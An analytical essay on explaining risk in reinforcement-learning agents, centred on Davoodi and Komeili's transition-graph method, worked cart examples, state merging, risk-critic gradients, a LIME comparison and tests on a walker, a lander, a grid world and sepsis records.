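risk = 0.5 − 0.25d + 0.25v

The direction of risk is therefore g = (−0.25, +0.25). Around (3, 1), the fitted risk falls by 0.25 with each extra unit of distance and rises by 0.25 with each extra unit of speed.

| State | Label | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
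| (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The fitted values aren't probabilities, as the −0.25 shows, but they are higher for every risky node than for any safe one. A classifier with the widest possible margin would also give the two features equal weights with opposite signs, so the shortcut hasn't changed the direction here.

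The weights in g are rates of change. They don't divide a risk estimate among the features, as an attribution in the strict sense would. The fitted risk at (3, 1) is 0, so there is nothing to divide, yet both features have clearly nonzero weights. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. If one unit of distance were a metre and someone recorded it in centimetres instead, the weight of distance would shrink to −0.0025, and speed would look a hundred times as important. Comparing weights makes sense only after putting the features on comparable scales.

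### How far ahead to search

The depth n sets what counts as "local". If n is too small, the search may find no danger. From (3, 0) with n = 1, it reaches only (3, 0) and (2, 1), both safe, so there is no direction of risk. Davoodi and Komeili treat such a state as safe for at least n actions. This is useful to know, but it means only that the log contains no route of n actions or fewer into danger.

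Deeper searches find more danger, but they also bring in nodes that are less and less relevant to the present decision, and the computation can grow exponentially with depth. Davoodi and Komeili used a depth of 6 for their walker and allowed 10 for a simulated moon lander, whose graph was sparser.

Even for the cart, the answer changes with n. This table gives the least-squares result at (3, 1).

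| n | Nodes found | Risky nodes | Weight of distance | Weight of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 or more | 9 | 3 | −0.21 | +0.32 |

With n = 1, distance matters twice as much as speed, but with n = 3, speed matters one and a half times as much as distance. The third step adds only the node (1, 0), a cart standing safely right beside the edge, which is evidence that being close is survivable at low speed. The signs of the weights stay the same, so "slower and farther is safer" holds at every depth, but a ranking of the two features would depend on the choice of n. In this example, the widest-margin classifier weights the features equally at all three depths because it depends only on the nodes nearest the boundary. A careful user would try several depths and more than one linear model, and trust only the findings that hold across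 all of them.

At the dead end (1, 2), a forward search can't show which features raise risk, whatever the value of n. Every node ahead is risky, so all the labels are 1 and the fit gives speed and distance a weight of 0, although both matter there. The method is informative only at states where some of the futures ahead are still safe.

### Reachable states and actionable features

Searching along edges also keeps states that can't be reached from the current one out of the explanation. Many general explanation methods change the current state's features slightly and see how the prediction changes. For a cart at (3, 1), that could easily produce (2, 2), which differs by one unit in each feature. But the cart can never reach that state, because any move that brings its speed to 2 also moves it two steps forward. The dead end (1, 2) differs more from (3, 1) but is only one move away.

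Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) make the same point in *RACCER* about counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed state in which the agent would have acted differently. They measure how reachable such a state is by the number of actions needed to reach it, much as the graph search does with n. Their search tries out actions in the environment, so it needs a simulator, whereas the graph needs only logged transitions.

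Reachability doesn't make every weight in g useful, so Davoodi and Komeili want explanations in terms of *actionable features*, which a person can picture raising or lowering through some sequence of actions. A car's speed is actionable, but the terrain type of a particular map tile is not, since an agent can't turn lava into wall. In a grid world whose states consisted of such tiles, they replaced the tiles with the agent's coordinates before building the graph, which allows explanations a person can act on, such as "risk rises towards the right".

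Someone who knows the system has to pick the features beforehand or disregard the unhelpful ones afterwards, because the algorithm gives a weight to every feature it receives.

A feature can also be actionable in only one direction. The cart has no reverse gear, so its distance can fall but never rise. The weight of −0.25 on distance correctly shows that a cart farther away would be safer, but no action can move it farther away. Gajcin and Dusparic use a refused loan to distinguish explaining a past decision ("Had your income been higher you would have been approved") from advising the applicant to raise their income in future. At (3, 1), the distance part of g helps explain the risk, but only the speed part can be used as advice, which is to brake.

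### What goes missing without actions

The edges record only that one state followed another, not which action the agent took, how often the move happened, or whether the agent could have chosen it. So the graph gives every agent in a state the same explanation. At (3, 1), a policy that always brakes and one that always accelerates both get (−0.25, +0.25).

Leaving out actions means the algorithm never has to list the available ones, which would be impossible if, for example, an action could be any steering angle between two limits. The algorithm would also work on a log that didn't record actions.

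The drawback is that the graph doesn't distinguish transitions caused by chance from those caused by the chosen action. In the earlier example, a cart's brakes fail one time in five, with the same effect as holding. Holding already causes every move that a brake failure causes, so with a full log this cart has exactly the same 21 edges as the reliable one. It gets the same marks and the same g, although it is plainly more dangerous. By the definition of Hans and colleagues, every moving cart with such brakes is supercritical, because repeated failures are always possible, but the graph still marks only (1, 2).

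A single lucky transition can also hide a dead end. If a wheel jammed once and stopped a cart at (1, 2) short of the edge, the log would contain a transition from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and step 4 would remove the mark from the dead end. Davoodi and Komeili evidently saw this problem, since for hospital records they replaced the yes-or-no mark with a graded risk that weights each transition by how often it occurs.

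If the log records what each action does, a user can also compare actions by projecting the change in state that each one causes onto g, which means multiplying each feature's change by its weight and adding the products. This step is an illustration and not part of Davoodi and Komeili's method. At (3, 1), it gives the following results.

| Action | Next state | Change in (d, v) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
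| Accelerate | (1, 2) | (−2, +1) | +0.75 |
| Hold | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | +0.25 |
| Brake | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.25 |

The order is sensible. With the unreliable brakes, one in five attempts to brake has the same effect as holding, so the average score for braking is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 0.25 = −0.15, which recovers some of the lost information. But the score is only as accurate as the linear fit, and it covers a single action, so it still ignores what the agent will do afterwards.

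Other graph methods use the policy to build the graph. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also begin with recorded transitions, but they discard every one in which the explained policy would have acted differently. They then group the remaining states by the policy's action and its expected reward, and label each edge with an action and a probability. For the policy that always accelerates, the only remaining path from (3, 1) goes through (1, 2) to a fall. For the one that always brakes, the only move from (3, 1) is to (3, 0), where the cart stays. These graphs describe the two agents correctly, but they contain very few nodes for fitting a direction of risk. The braking agent's graph has no risky node ahead of (3, 1), and the accelerating agent's has three nodes in a row, the last two risky.

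*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) keeps the actions on the edges and adds a risk critic trained for the policy being explained. Each node is a cluster of similar states and shows the critic's average risk over that cluster. Because the critic is trained for one policy, the same situation can have a different risk for a different agent. But the graph has to be built from episodes of the agent being explained, so a log from another driver would not be enough. As before, a node's risk is a single number, with no weights to show which features produced it.

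### When danger lies on two sides

A linear model can represent risk that rises or falls with a feature, but not risk that is high at both extremes. Suppose a second cart moves one step left or right along a platform and falls off at position −2 or +2. From the middle, a search with n = 2 finds the positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The least-squares slope is exactly 0, and the fitted risk is 0.4 everywhere. Position therefore has the same weight in g as an irrelevant feature would, even though this cart's risk depends only on position.

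At position +1 the method does better with n = 2. The search finds only the right-hand edge and gives position a weight of +0.3, which correctly shows that moving right raises risk. With n = 3 the search also finds the left-hand edge, and the weight drops back to 0. The deeper search therefore gives a less useful answer, even though it has more information about the danger.

Many real quantities behave like this. Blood pressure, for example, can be fatal when it is too low or too high, and a model fitted to patients on both sides may give it almost no weight. If the search happens to find more danger on one side, g will point that way and the other side will look safe. Davoodi and Komeili leave environments with several distinct areas of risk to future work. A weight near 0 means that a feature is unimportant only if the model fits, so for now a simple precaution is to check the fitted values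 as well as the weights. For the first cart, the fitted values separate risky nodes from safe ones perfectly, while for the second they are the same for every node.

### Comparing what two policies lead to

Logged transitions can also support explanations that use no feature weights. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from questions of the form "why do you do this instead of that?" They use a transition model that predicts the next state from both a state and an action, which can be learned from data if the true dynamics are unknown. They use this model to simulate the agent's policy and the policy the user has in mind for some number of steps, then report the difference in what happens.

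The user's question rarely amounts to a full policy, so the method constructs one. It adds to the agent's own action values an extra value for the actions the user asked about:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t holds the agent's learned values, and Q_I adds just enough for the agent to choose the user's actions. The rewards that determine Q_I shrink by the factor exp(−(D/σ)²), where D is the distance between the simulated state and the present one, and σ sets how quickly the effect fades. At D = 3σ the factor is about 0.0001, and the agent behaves as it usually would. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms a person would use, such as "next to a trap".

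Suppose someone asks why the always-accelerating cart doesn't brake at (3, 1). The model predicts that the agent's policy leads to (1, 2) and then a fall, while braking leads to a standstill at (3, 0). The explanation is that only the agent's policy leads to a fall. An agent that always brakes would have a different explanation in the same state. But the explanation doesn't show whether speed or distance caused the fall, and it depends on someone thinking of a good alternative to ask about.

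The method also requires the agent's action values, which a human doctor doesn't have, and a log with enough examples of the alternative action for the model to predict its effects. The simplest version follows only the most probable next state at each step, which makes it poorly suited to explaining risk. For example, a cart at (2, 1) that uses its unreliable brakes will most probably stop, so the predicted path leaves out its 4% chance of falling. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead build a chain of states with probabilities, which seems necessary for rare failures.

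It is unclear whether such contrasts serve people better. In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants pairs of example explanations from a small grid world. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave ample information over explanations of a single action, though the best single action was mostly obvious in such a simple world. The survey did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and that the complete ones were never worse if they were a reasonable size. That would favour showing both predicted paths in full for a case as small as the cart's.

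## What changes when states and actions are continuous?

The whole-number cart has only nine states to start from, and they keep recurring, so its log can contain every possible move. With continuous features, the cart might pass through (2.13, 0.87) once and never again. A graph with one node per state would then be a set of separate chains, one for each run, and no node would have exits to both a fall and safety. Davoodi and Komeili therefore let nearby states share a node. Their graph also works with continuous actions because it leaves actions out.

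### Merging nearby states

The method first scales every feature to the range 0 to 1. For the cart, this means dividing distance by 3 and speed by 2. The first logged state then becomes the *representative* of the first node. Each later state joins an existing node if it lies within a straight-line distance ε of that node's representative. Otherwise it starts a new node. A transition between states in different nodes becomes an edge, and a node counts as risky if it contains even one fatal state. The risk marks then spread backwards as before.

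To explain a new state, the method looks up the nearest representative. The linear model also uses only representatives, so it treats all the states in a node as identical, although two of them can be up to 2ε apart.

### Too small a radius

Suppose a log holds two runs of a continuous cart. In one, the cart rolls from (3, 1) through (2, 1) and (1, 1), then goes over the edge. In the other, it rolls from (2.98, 1.02) to (1.96, 1.02), then brakes and stops near distance 1.94. After scaling, the starting states are 0.012 apart and the second states are 0.017 apart.

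With ε = 0.005, no states from different runs merge. Every state in the first run leads only to the fall, so the algorithm marks them all as dead ends, even (3, 1), where the cart has plenty of room to brake. Every state in the second run counts as safe. Davoodi and Komeili describe this failure, which also makes it impossible to explain the risk, because a forward search follows a single run and finds only risky nodes or only safe ones, while the linear model needs both.

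With ε = 0.05, the runs share their first two nodes. The node at (2, 1) now has one exit towards the fall and another towards a stop, so it loses its mark. A search from (3, 1) finds both outcomes. The mark stays on (1, 1) because no run in this log braked there.

### Too large a radius

For the whole-number cart, one unit of distance is 0.33 after scaling and one unit of speed is 0.5. A radius of 0.35 therefore merges states that differ by one unit of distance, and the result depends on which state comes first in the log.

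The same moves and the same radius can produce a false alarm or a missed dead end, depending on which state at speed 2 comes first. If (1, 2) comes first, its node also includes (2, 2) and the fall at (0, 2). Because the node contains a fatal state, (2, 2) looks hopeless although braking would save the cart. If (2, 2) comes first, its node also includes (1, 2) and (3, 2). Braking from (3, 2) leads to (2, 1). Unless (2, 1) has itself been merged with a fall, this gives the whole node a safe exit, and the dead end at (1, 2) is no longer marked.

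A route that no cart could follow hides the dead end. It enters the node at (1, 2) and leaves it from (3, 2). *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (Emmons, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two similar-looking images, one of a bottle standing on a table and one of a bottle about to fall off. Merging the images would imply that the second bottle can still be saved.

Merging also complicates the rule that a cart at rest needs an edge from its node to itself. If a log records a cart ten times a second, a cart that can no longer stop may stay inside one node for several records. Counting those records as an exit would make it look as if the cart could stay there, and the algorithm would never mark the node. Davoodi and Komeili avoid this by drawing edges only between different nodes, but then a cart at rest lacks the edge it needs. One possible fix is to keep an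 edge from a node to itself only when the state has barely changed.

### Four graphs compared

Davoodi and Komeili found that the trade-offs in choosing ε were mostly gradual. Their four graphs differ enormously in how much they merge.

| Log | Features | ε | Logged transitions or states | Nodes | Logged per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 0.2 | 600,000 | 150,000 | 4 |
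| Moon lander | 8 | 0.1 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Grid world | 2 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 42 | 24,000 |
| Intensive-care records | 47 | 0.2 | 270,000 | 170,000 | 1.6 |

The grid world has discrete states that recur, and its radius is too small to merge any of them. The lander's graph depends most on merging, and with 100 transitions per node, many of its nodes probably have several outgoing edges.

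The walker's graph averages only 4 per node, but only about 900 of its 150,000 nodes (0.6%) were risky. That share would probably be larger if whole failed runs had turned into dead ends, unless falls were rare. Some regions could still have almost no merging despite this average.

### What 1.6 states per node implies

In the intensive-care graph, at least 70,000 of the 170,000 nodes must hold exactly one state, because giving each node one state leaves only 100,000 states to share among them. The true number of single-state nodes is probably higher because nodes for common conditions will hold a disproportionate number of the remaining states. Some nodes with multiple states may hold only successive readings from one patient.

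This matters for the graded risk that Davoodi and Komeili used here. A node starts at 0 if no patient died in it. Otherwise it starts at 0.5 plus half the fraction of its states in which the patient died. The algorithm then updates every node 50 times:

new risk = 0.99 × old risk + 0.01 × √(average squared risk of the next nodes)

The average weights each next node by the number of logged transitions to it.

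Suppose a patient died and none of their states share a node with anyone else's. The last node starts with a risk of 1, and we assume it stays there because nothing follows it. After 50 updates, the node from four hours earlier has a risk of 0.39, the one from eight hours earlier 0.09, and the one from twelve hours earlier 0.01. An equally isolated patient who survived has a risk of 0 throughout. These numbers would be the same whatever the patients' blood pressure was, because they depend only on the recorded outcome and how far each node is from it. A risk curve that rises before a recorded death is therefore weak evidence that the graph has detected danger.

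The feature weights are even less reliable. If a search six steps ahead stays within one patient's chain, it finds seven nodes, and infinitely many sets of 47 weights fit seven points equally well.

### How features and distance affect merging

If two states differ by the same amount δ in each of k features, they are δ√k apart. They can share a node only if δ is at most ε/√k. That limit is 4.1% of a feature's range for the walker, 3.5% for the lander and, if the hospital data had the same scaling, 2.9% for the patients.

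These tolerances are similar, so the difference in merging probably comes mainly from the number of features. Dividing each feature's range into ten parts gives 10⁸ combinations for 8 features and 10⁴⁷ for 47. Real states occupy only a small fraction of these combinations, but each extra feature can still prevent two states from merging.

A feature can affect which node a state is assigned to even if it has little to do with risk. Ten of the walker's 24 features are laser readings of its surroundings, which Davoodi and Komeili found unhelpful for explaining falls. Because of these readings, the same posture on different ground could be assigned to a different node.

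Yes-or-no features have an even stronger effect. The 44 variables that Fatemi and colleagues used for septic patients include sex, re-admission and mechanical ventilation. If these are coded as 0 and 1, two states that differ in any of them are at least 1 apart, five times the radius of 0.2. Sex and re-admission also don't change during a patient's stay, so a graph using both would split into four parts with no edges between them. A man's record could then never show what might happen to a woman in an otherwise identical condition.

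Scaling a feature to the range from 0 to 1 can also make it almost irrelevant. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, the middle half of the readings for SGOT, a liver enzyme, lies between 22 and 74. If one patient had a reading of 10,000, scaling would shrink that spread to about 0.005. Anyone relying on such a graph should check how the features affect the distances before choosing ε.

### Grouping states by where they lead

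The fixed radius does have an advantage over ordinary clustering. *Value Memory Graph* (Zhu, Li and Elhoseiny, 2022) compares it with k-means, which divides the data into a chosen number of clusters, by using the resulting graphs to control simulated robots. The fixed radius scored higher on seven of nine tasks, including a kitchen task where it scored 68.8 against 18.3 for k-means. The paper suggests that k-means distorts the graph because its clusters vary in size. For risk, this could mean that a few rare dangerous states get grouped into a large cluster and go unnoticed. But the scores only measure how well the robots performed, so they don't show whether a fixed radius makes explanations more accurate.

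Zhu and colleagues also replaced the raw features with a learned space in which states a few steps apart lie close together even if they look different, which can shorten the graph. In their medium-sized maze, each edge covered about 15 real steps on average, so a search depth of n would no longer mean n actions.

A dead end is also only one step from the last survivable state before it, so a distance that measures only closeness in time can merge the two. Emmons and colleagues avoid this with a stricter test called two-way consistency. With d(x, y) as the number of steps from x to y, states s₁ and s₂ can merge only if, for every other state w,

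|d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ and |d(w, s₁) − d(w, s₂)| ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen tolerance. The cart can get from (2, 2) to a standstill at (1, 0) in two moves, but it can never get there from (1, 2), so these states would stay apart. Emmons and colleagues prove that merging in this way lengthens a shortest path of k edges by at most 2kτ.

The difficulty is that the step counts must be learned. The resulting graphs still contained false edges, and having the agent try to follow them helped remove them. That is impossible with only a log, and a single false edge to a safe state can hide a dead end.

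States can also be grouped by their expected outcomes. *BATS* (2022), a method for joining logged runs, uses a distance that is never smaller than the difference between two states' values under a given policy. If those values measured the risk of failure, states close together would have similar risks. But one patient with very low blood pressure and another with very high blood pressure may have the same risk, and merging them would hide the role of blood pressure. The distance also depends on the policy, as do the groups in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which follow the explained policy's likely paths. Such groups describe that policy better, but a log from a different policy may not contain those paths.

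### A neural model of the transitions

Training a network to predict the next state from the current state and action avoids merging. Davoodi and Komeili suggest this as future work, partly because a network could extrapolate to states that don't appear in the log. Saulières describes causal models that are learned from an agent's interactions and explain how an action affects each feature of the next state.

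One could get a direction of risk from such a network by sampling many action sequences from the current state and using the network to predict where each leads. These predicted runs are called *rollouts*. One would then label the predicted states as risky or safe and fit the same linear model to get the feature weights. The actions can take any value, and the sample can be as large as needed, which helps when there are 47 weights to fit. But the actions have to be sampled from some agent, and the rollouts cover the states that agent would reach, so random actions may miss states the explained policy would reach.

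The network's predictions introduce a new source of error. Suppose the network has learned that braking lowers the cart's speed by 1.1, when the true figure is 1. Starting from (1, 2), it predicts a speed of 0.9 and a remaining distance of 0.1, followed by a stop, but the real cart falls. A 10% error in the predicted effect of one action makes the dead end look survivable. Errors also accumulate over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one, and Emmons and colleagues note that this makes planning over long horizons difficult.

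A network that predicts only the average next state also misses rare failures. If the cart's brakes fail one time in five, the average effect of braking is to lower the speed by 0.8, which never happens. Rollouts would then miss the 4% chance of falling from (2, 1), as they do when they follow only the most probable next state. The network has to predict a distribution over next states, and the rollouts have to sample from it.

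### The gradient of a risk critic

A risk critic offers a shorter route. If V_c(s) is its estimate of risk in state s, the gradient

g = (∂V_c/∂f₁, …, ∂V_c/∂fₙ)

gives the rate at which the estimate changes with each feature. Standard software can compute this for a neural network in one backward pass, with no radius, search depth or rollouts. The gradient also reflects whichever policy the critic assumes. If the critic takes a continuous action as an input, its gradient with respect to the action shows whether slightly harder braking would lower the risk. Killian and colleagues tested their critics only with discrete actions, and note that continuous ones may require changes.

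However, an accurate risk estimate can have an inaccurate gradient. Suppose a critic's estimate differs from the true risk by 0.01 × sin(100d), where d is the cart's distance from the edge. The estimate is always within 0.01 of the true risk, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 1 per unit of distance, which is four times the weight of 0.25 that the graph gave distance at (3, 1). The gradient is also close to 0 wherever the risk is almost flat, including deep inside a dead end. It describes tiny changes in each feature separately, whether or not any action could produce them.

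A log can constrain the gradient directly. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a safety function B that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They use it to correct a controller's unsafe actions. Along with a model of the transitions, they train B to satisfy

∇B(x) · (predicted rate of change of x) + γB(x) ≥ 0

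for logged moves into safe states. Here x is the state, ∇B is the gradient of B, and γ is a positive constant rather than a discount factor. As B approaches 0, the condition leaves less and less room for it to fall.

This constrains the gradient only along the moves in the log, which may not be enough to separate the features. At (3, 1), accelerating changes the state by (−2, +1), and the graph's direction of risk, (−0.25, +0.25), gives that move a score of 0.75. The move would get the same score from (−0.375, 0), which puts all the weight on distance, and from (0, +0.75), which puts it all on speed. Braking changes only the speed, so we can distinguish these explanations if the log includes braking, but not if the driver always accelerated.

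Tabbara and Sibai also add a penalty that lowers the safety score of unfamiliar states, even safe ones. This is sensible for a controller that should avoid states where its estimates are unreliable. In an explanation, though, a feature could get a large weight because its value is rare rather than dangerous.

### When the state is a learned encoding

Many critics take an encoding of the measured features as input, not the features themselves. Fatemi and colleagues' risk networks, for example, receive only an encoding of 64 numbers, and Tabbara and Sibai's image-based version compresses a 64-by-64-pixel image. A gradient with respect to such an encoding might show that risk rises with the seventeenth number, which would mean nothing to a doctor or an engineer.

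The chain rule can carry the weights back to the original inputs. If z₁, z₂, … are the encoded numbers, then the weight of a measured feature fᵢ is

∂V_c/∂fᵢ = Σⱼ (∂V_c/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂fᵢ)

Suppose an encoder represents the cart by z₁ = d − v and z₂ = d + v, neither of which anyone measured. The earlier linear fit, 0.5 − 0.25d + 0.25v, becomes 0.5 − 0.25z₁, with all the weight on z₁ and none on z₂. Converting back to distance and speed gives the original weights, −0.25 for distance and +0.25 for speed. Another encoder might use different coordinates, but if it preserved the same risk function, the weights on distance and speed would be the same.

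Real encoders make this harder. An encoding of a patient's history depends on earlier readings as well as the latest ones. A 72-hour stay recorded every four hours has 18 sets of 44 measurements, so the chain rule gives 792 weights, plus more for past treatments. Summing the blood pressure weights over time would shorten the list, but a later rise could cancel out a harmful early fall. Only some of the weights could guide a decision, because nobody can change yesterday's readings. For an image, the weights apply to pixels, and someone still has to translate them into a quantity such as the distance to an obstacle.

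The encoder may also have discarded information that matters for risk. Before training the risk networks, Fatemi and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the next set of measurements. A measurement that helps little with that prediction could have almost no effect on the 64 numbers, even if it affects survival. The chain rule would then give that measurement a weight close to 0.

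## What have tests of the transition-graph method shown?

Davoodi and Komeili tested their method on a simulated two-legged walker, a simulated moon lander, a small grid with lava in it, and the hospital records of patients with sepsis. The method marks nodes as risky or safe, and it produces a direction of risk g, whose weights are the explanation. Either the marks or the weights could be wrong. The measurements in these tests mostly concern the marks, and the main evidence for the weights is that they looked sensible to Davoodi and Komeili themselves.

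### One state of the walker

The walker is a standard problem from OpenAI's Gym, a public collection of simulated environments. Its actions are continuous, and its state has 24 features, such as the angles and speeds of its joints. The fatal states are those in which the walker falls. Davoodi and Komeili trained their agent with TD3, a common learning algorithm for continuous actions.

They then computed g for one example state. Among the features they considered actionable, the angle and speed of the joint between the front leg and the body had the largest weights. They take this to mean that increasing the angle and speed would put the walker in a risky situation, which agrees with their intuition that it would fall on its face. They call the results promising.

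The explanation depends heavily on the restriction to actionable features. The paper sets aside the body's tilt and vertical speed because a person can hardly picture controlling them. It also discounts horizontal speed because a walker obviously slows down as it falls. That makes slowing down a symptom of the fall rather than a cause, and the linear fit can't tell the two apart because it only compares risky nodes with safe ones. The leg angle could be a symptom too. In a simulator, one could check by restarting from the same state with the leg slightly further forward and counting the falls, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

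### Three agents and their distance from danger

In a larger experiment, Davoodi and Komeili compared three versions of the same agent from different stages of training, for both the walker and the lander. They call these versions bad, better and good.

| | Walker | Moon lander |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agent | 130,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs |
| Better agent | 320,000 epochs | 23,000 epochs |
| Good agent | 700,000 epochs | 350,000 epochs |
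| Search depth | 6 | 10 |

They recorded a run of each agent and, at every time step, counted the edges between the agent's current node and the nearest risky node. If the search found no risky node within its depth limit, the curve shows the limit.

The lander succeeds only if it lands in the designated area, but only a crash counts as fatal, so an agent that lands gently in the wrong place fails without a fatal outcome. Davoodi and Komeili defined risk this way to see how the method behaves when risk and failure differ.

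They report a noticeable difference between the walker agents and conclude from the lander tests that the method still gives useful information about riskiness. But each curve shows a single run and they give no averages, so it is unclear how much the curves vary between runs of the same agent.

All of the plotted runs were also non-fatal. Without falls, they can't show whether the distance decreases before one, which is the obvious test of such a measure.

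The log may explain part of the difference. A beginner falls often, so most logged falls probably come from early in training and lie close to the states a beginner visits. A well-trained agent moves differently and passes through states with few logged falls nearby. Its distance from danger would look large if those states were safe, but also if the log held too little data on failures there. If an epoch here means one interaction, the good walker may even have trained past the end of its log, which holds about 600,000 interactions.

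The three agents are also the ones whose training produced the log, which makes this a fairly easy test for a method meant to explain any agent in an environment. An agent from another source that walked differently would have been a harder test.

Davoodi and Komeili use the distance as a proxy for the number of actions, but the two can differ. A move within a node adds no edge, so ten edges in the lander's heavily merged graph may cover many more than ten actions. Merging can also create shortcuts that no lander could take, which would make the distance too short.

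Even perfect curves would support only the risk marks. The distances depend on the marks and the edges but not on g, so reversing the sign of every feature weight would make each explanation point away from danger without changing any of the six curves.

### A whole run as a picture

To examine the weights over time, Davoodi and Komeili drew g for every step of a run in a single image. Each column is a time step and each row is a feature. Blue means risk rises with the feature, red means risk falls, and white means the weight is near 0. The image for the bad walker is 1,000 pixels wide and 24 high.

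Each column of the image was scaled separately so that its largest absolute weight became 1. A strong direction of risk therefore looks as vivid as a barely detectable one. The image can show which features mattered most at a given moment, but not when the danger was greatest.

For the bad walker, the direction stayed similar through most of the run. Judging mainly from the angles of the two hip joints, the researchers concluded that the agent's posture made it likely to fall in one particular way, apparently backwards. In the single-state example, the predicted fall was forwards. Both predictions can be right, because g is local and the two explanations may concern quite different postures. But the run used for the image didn't end in a fall, so the prediction couldn't be compared with an actual one. Visual inspection can rule out few explanations if forward and backward falls both count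 as sensible.

The walker's unhelpful laser readings had some of the largest weights. Davoodi and Komeili respond that people can usually pick out the useful features because they understand the environment. This is reasonable for a walking robot, since most people know roughly what makes a body fall over, but it is less reassuring when readers want the explanation because they don't know what is causing the danger. If irrelevant features can get large weights, a large weight on a hip joint is also weaker evidence that the hip matters.

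The best evidence for the weights is in the lander's image, where the direction of risk reversed almost completely for part of the run. Davoodi and Komeili attribute this to a change of tilt, since a lander is in danger of tipping further in the direction it already leans and crashing. A single linear model of the whole environment would miss this, much as the fit for the cart between two edges gave position a weight of 0. The reversal suggests that a local fit can identify the nearer of two dangers and switch sides when the situation changes.

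Even here, checking which weights change sign would have been a sharper test. The lander's features are its horizontal and vertical position and speed, its tilt and rate of turning, and whether each leg touches the ground. If left and right simply swapped roles, the weights on tilt, turning and horizontal movement should change sign, but those on height and vertical speed should not. If the vertical weights reversed too, something other than tilt was involved. Davoodi and Komeili don't make this comparison, and they dismiss the weight on height because crashes always happen near the ground.

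### Lava behind a wall

The only comparison with another explanation method was with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in the grid world. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016 to explain single predictions of any machine-learning model. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) object in their survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that methods of this kind explain only the current decision and leave out the rest of the decision-making process.

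The agent in the grid can move one tile forward or turn 90 degrees to the left or right. It observes a 5-by-5 square of tiles that starts at its own position and extends ahead of it, so each feature is the type of terrain on one tile. Davoodi and Komeili replaced these features with x and y coordinates, which they started at (0, 0) and updated from the agent's actions.

From the starting position, searches with n = 3 and every other depth tested up to n = 10 found no risky node, so the method gave no direction of risk. The coordinates leave out which way the agent faces, so turning on the spot doesn't lead to a new node, and every edge stands for at least one move forward. Ten edges therefore take at least ten actions. The map is tiny, and the random agent that produced the log had probably tried every move near the start many times, so missing data is unlikely to explain the result. The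 agent seems to be safe for at least ten actions.

For LIME, they shifted x and y independently by random whole numbers from −3 to 3, discarded positions inside walls, and labelled lava tiles 1 and all other tiles 0. LIME returned g = (53.74, 0), meaning that risk rises towards the right. There was lava to the right, but walls blocked the way. The size of 53.74 has no obvious meaning, because the labels are only 0 and 1. They encoded the shifts as 14 yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible shift in x or y, and don't explain how they converted the 14 weights into the two components of g.

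LIME's answer poorly explains what endangers the agent now, because no short sequence of the agent's own actions leads to the lava beyond the wall. The answer is true in the sense that an agent a few tiles further right could be in lava, and it would be useful if something could lift the agent over the wall.

LIME's error comes from the choice of states, not from the linear model, which both methods use. Removing positions inside walls was not enough, because the positions behind the walls remained. If someone also removed every position the agent can't reach within n actions, LIME would find no lava either. Replacing the lava labels with a good risk critic would not fix the problem, because the critic would correctly rate positions beside the lava as dangerous, and LIME would still sample them.

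Ignoring transitions doesn't always do harm, as the cart near the edge shows. Take the cart at (3, 1) and change its distance by 0, −1 or −2 and its speed by −1, 0 or 1. This gives all nine states in which the cart hasn't fallen, including (2, 2) and (3, 2), which it can't reach from (3, 1). If the dead end (1, 2) has the label 1 and the others have 0, an equally weighted least-squares fit gives

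g = (−1/6, +1/6)

This is the same direction as the graph's (−0.25, +0.25) for n = 2. The unreachable states did not distort this result because speed and distance affect the risk in much the same way in reachable and unreachable states. In the grid, by contrast, a wall separated two regions with similar coordinates but very different risks.

Davoodi and Komeili admit that the grid is an extreme case, yet they conclude that LIME and other perturbation-based methods are not suitable for reinforcement learning. That claim is too broad to rest on one position on one map that they designed themselves. The example does show that such a method can warn of a danger the agent can't reach, so anyone who uses one should check whether the altered states are reachable. Finding out how often this happens in ordinary environments would require testing many maps and starting positions, which could be generated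 automatically.

### The intensive-care records

In the hospital test on MIMIC-III records, Davoodi and Komeili used the graded risk described earlier because patients in similar conditions may die or survive. A node in which any patient died starts at 0.5 plus half its share of deaths, and every other node starts at 0. Then 50 rounds of updates carry the risk backwards through the graph.

A node where one patient in 100 died starts at 0.505, so the starting value can't be a probability of death. The floor of 0.5 is meant to keep the signal from getting lost in the repeated averaging, but it makes one death in 100 look about half as bad as 100 deaths in 100.

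The square root causes another distortion. Suppose one move in 100 from a node leads to a risk of 1 and the other 99 lead to a risk of 0. The average risk is 0.01, but the formula squares the risks, averages them and then takes the square root, which gives 0.1. The rare bad outcome counts ten times as much as in an ordinary average.

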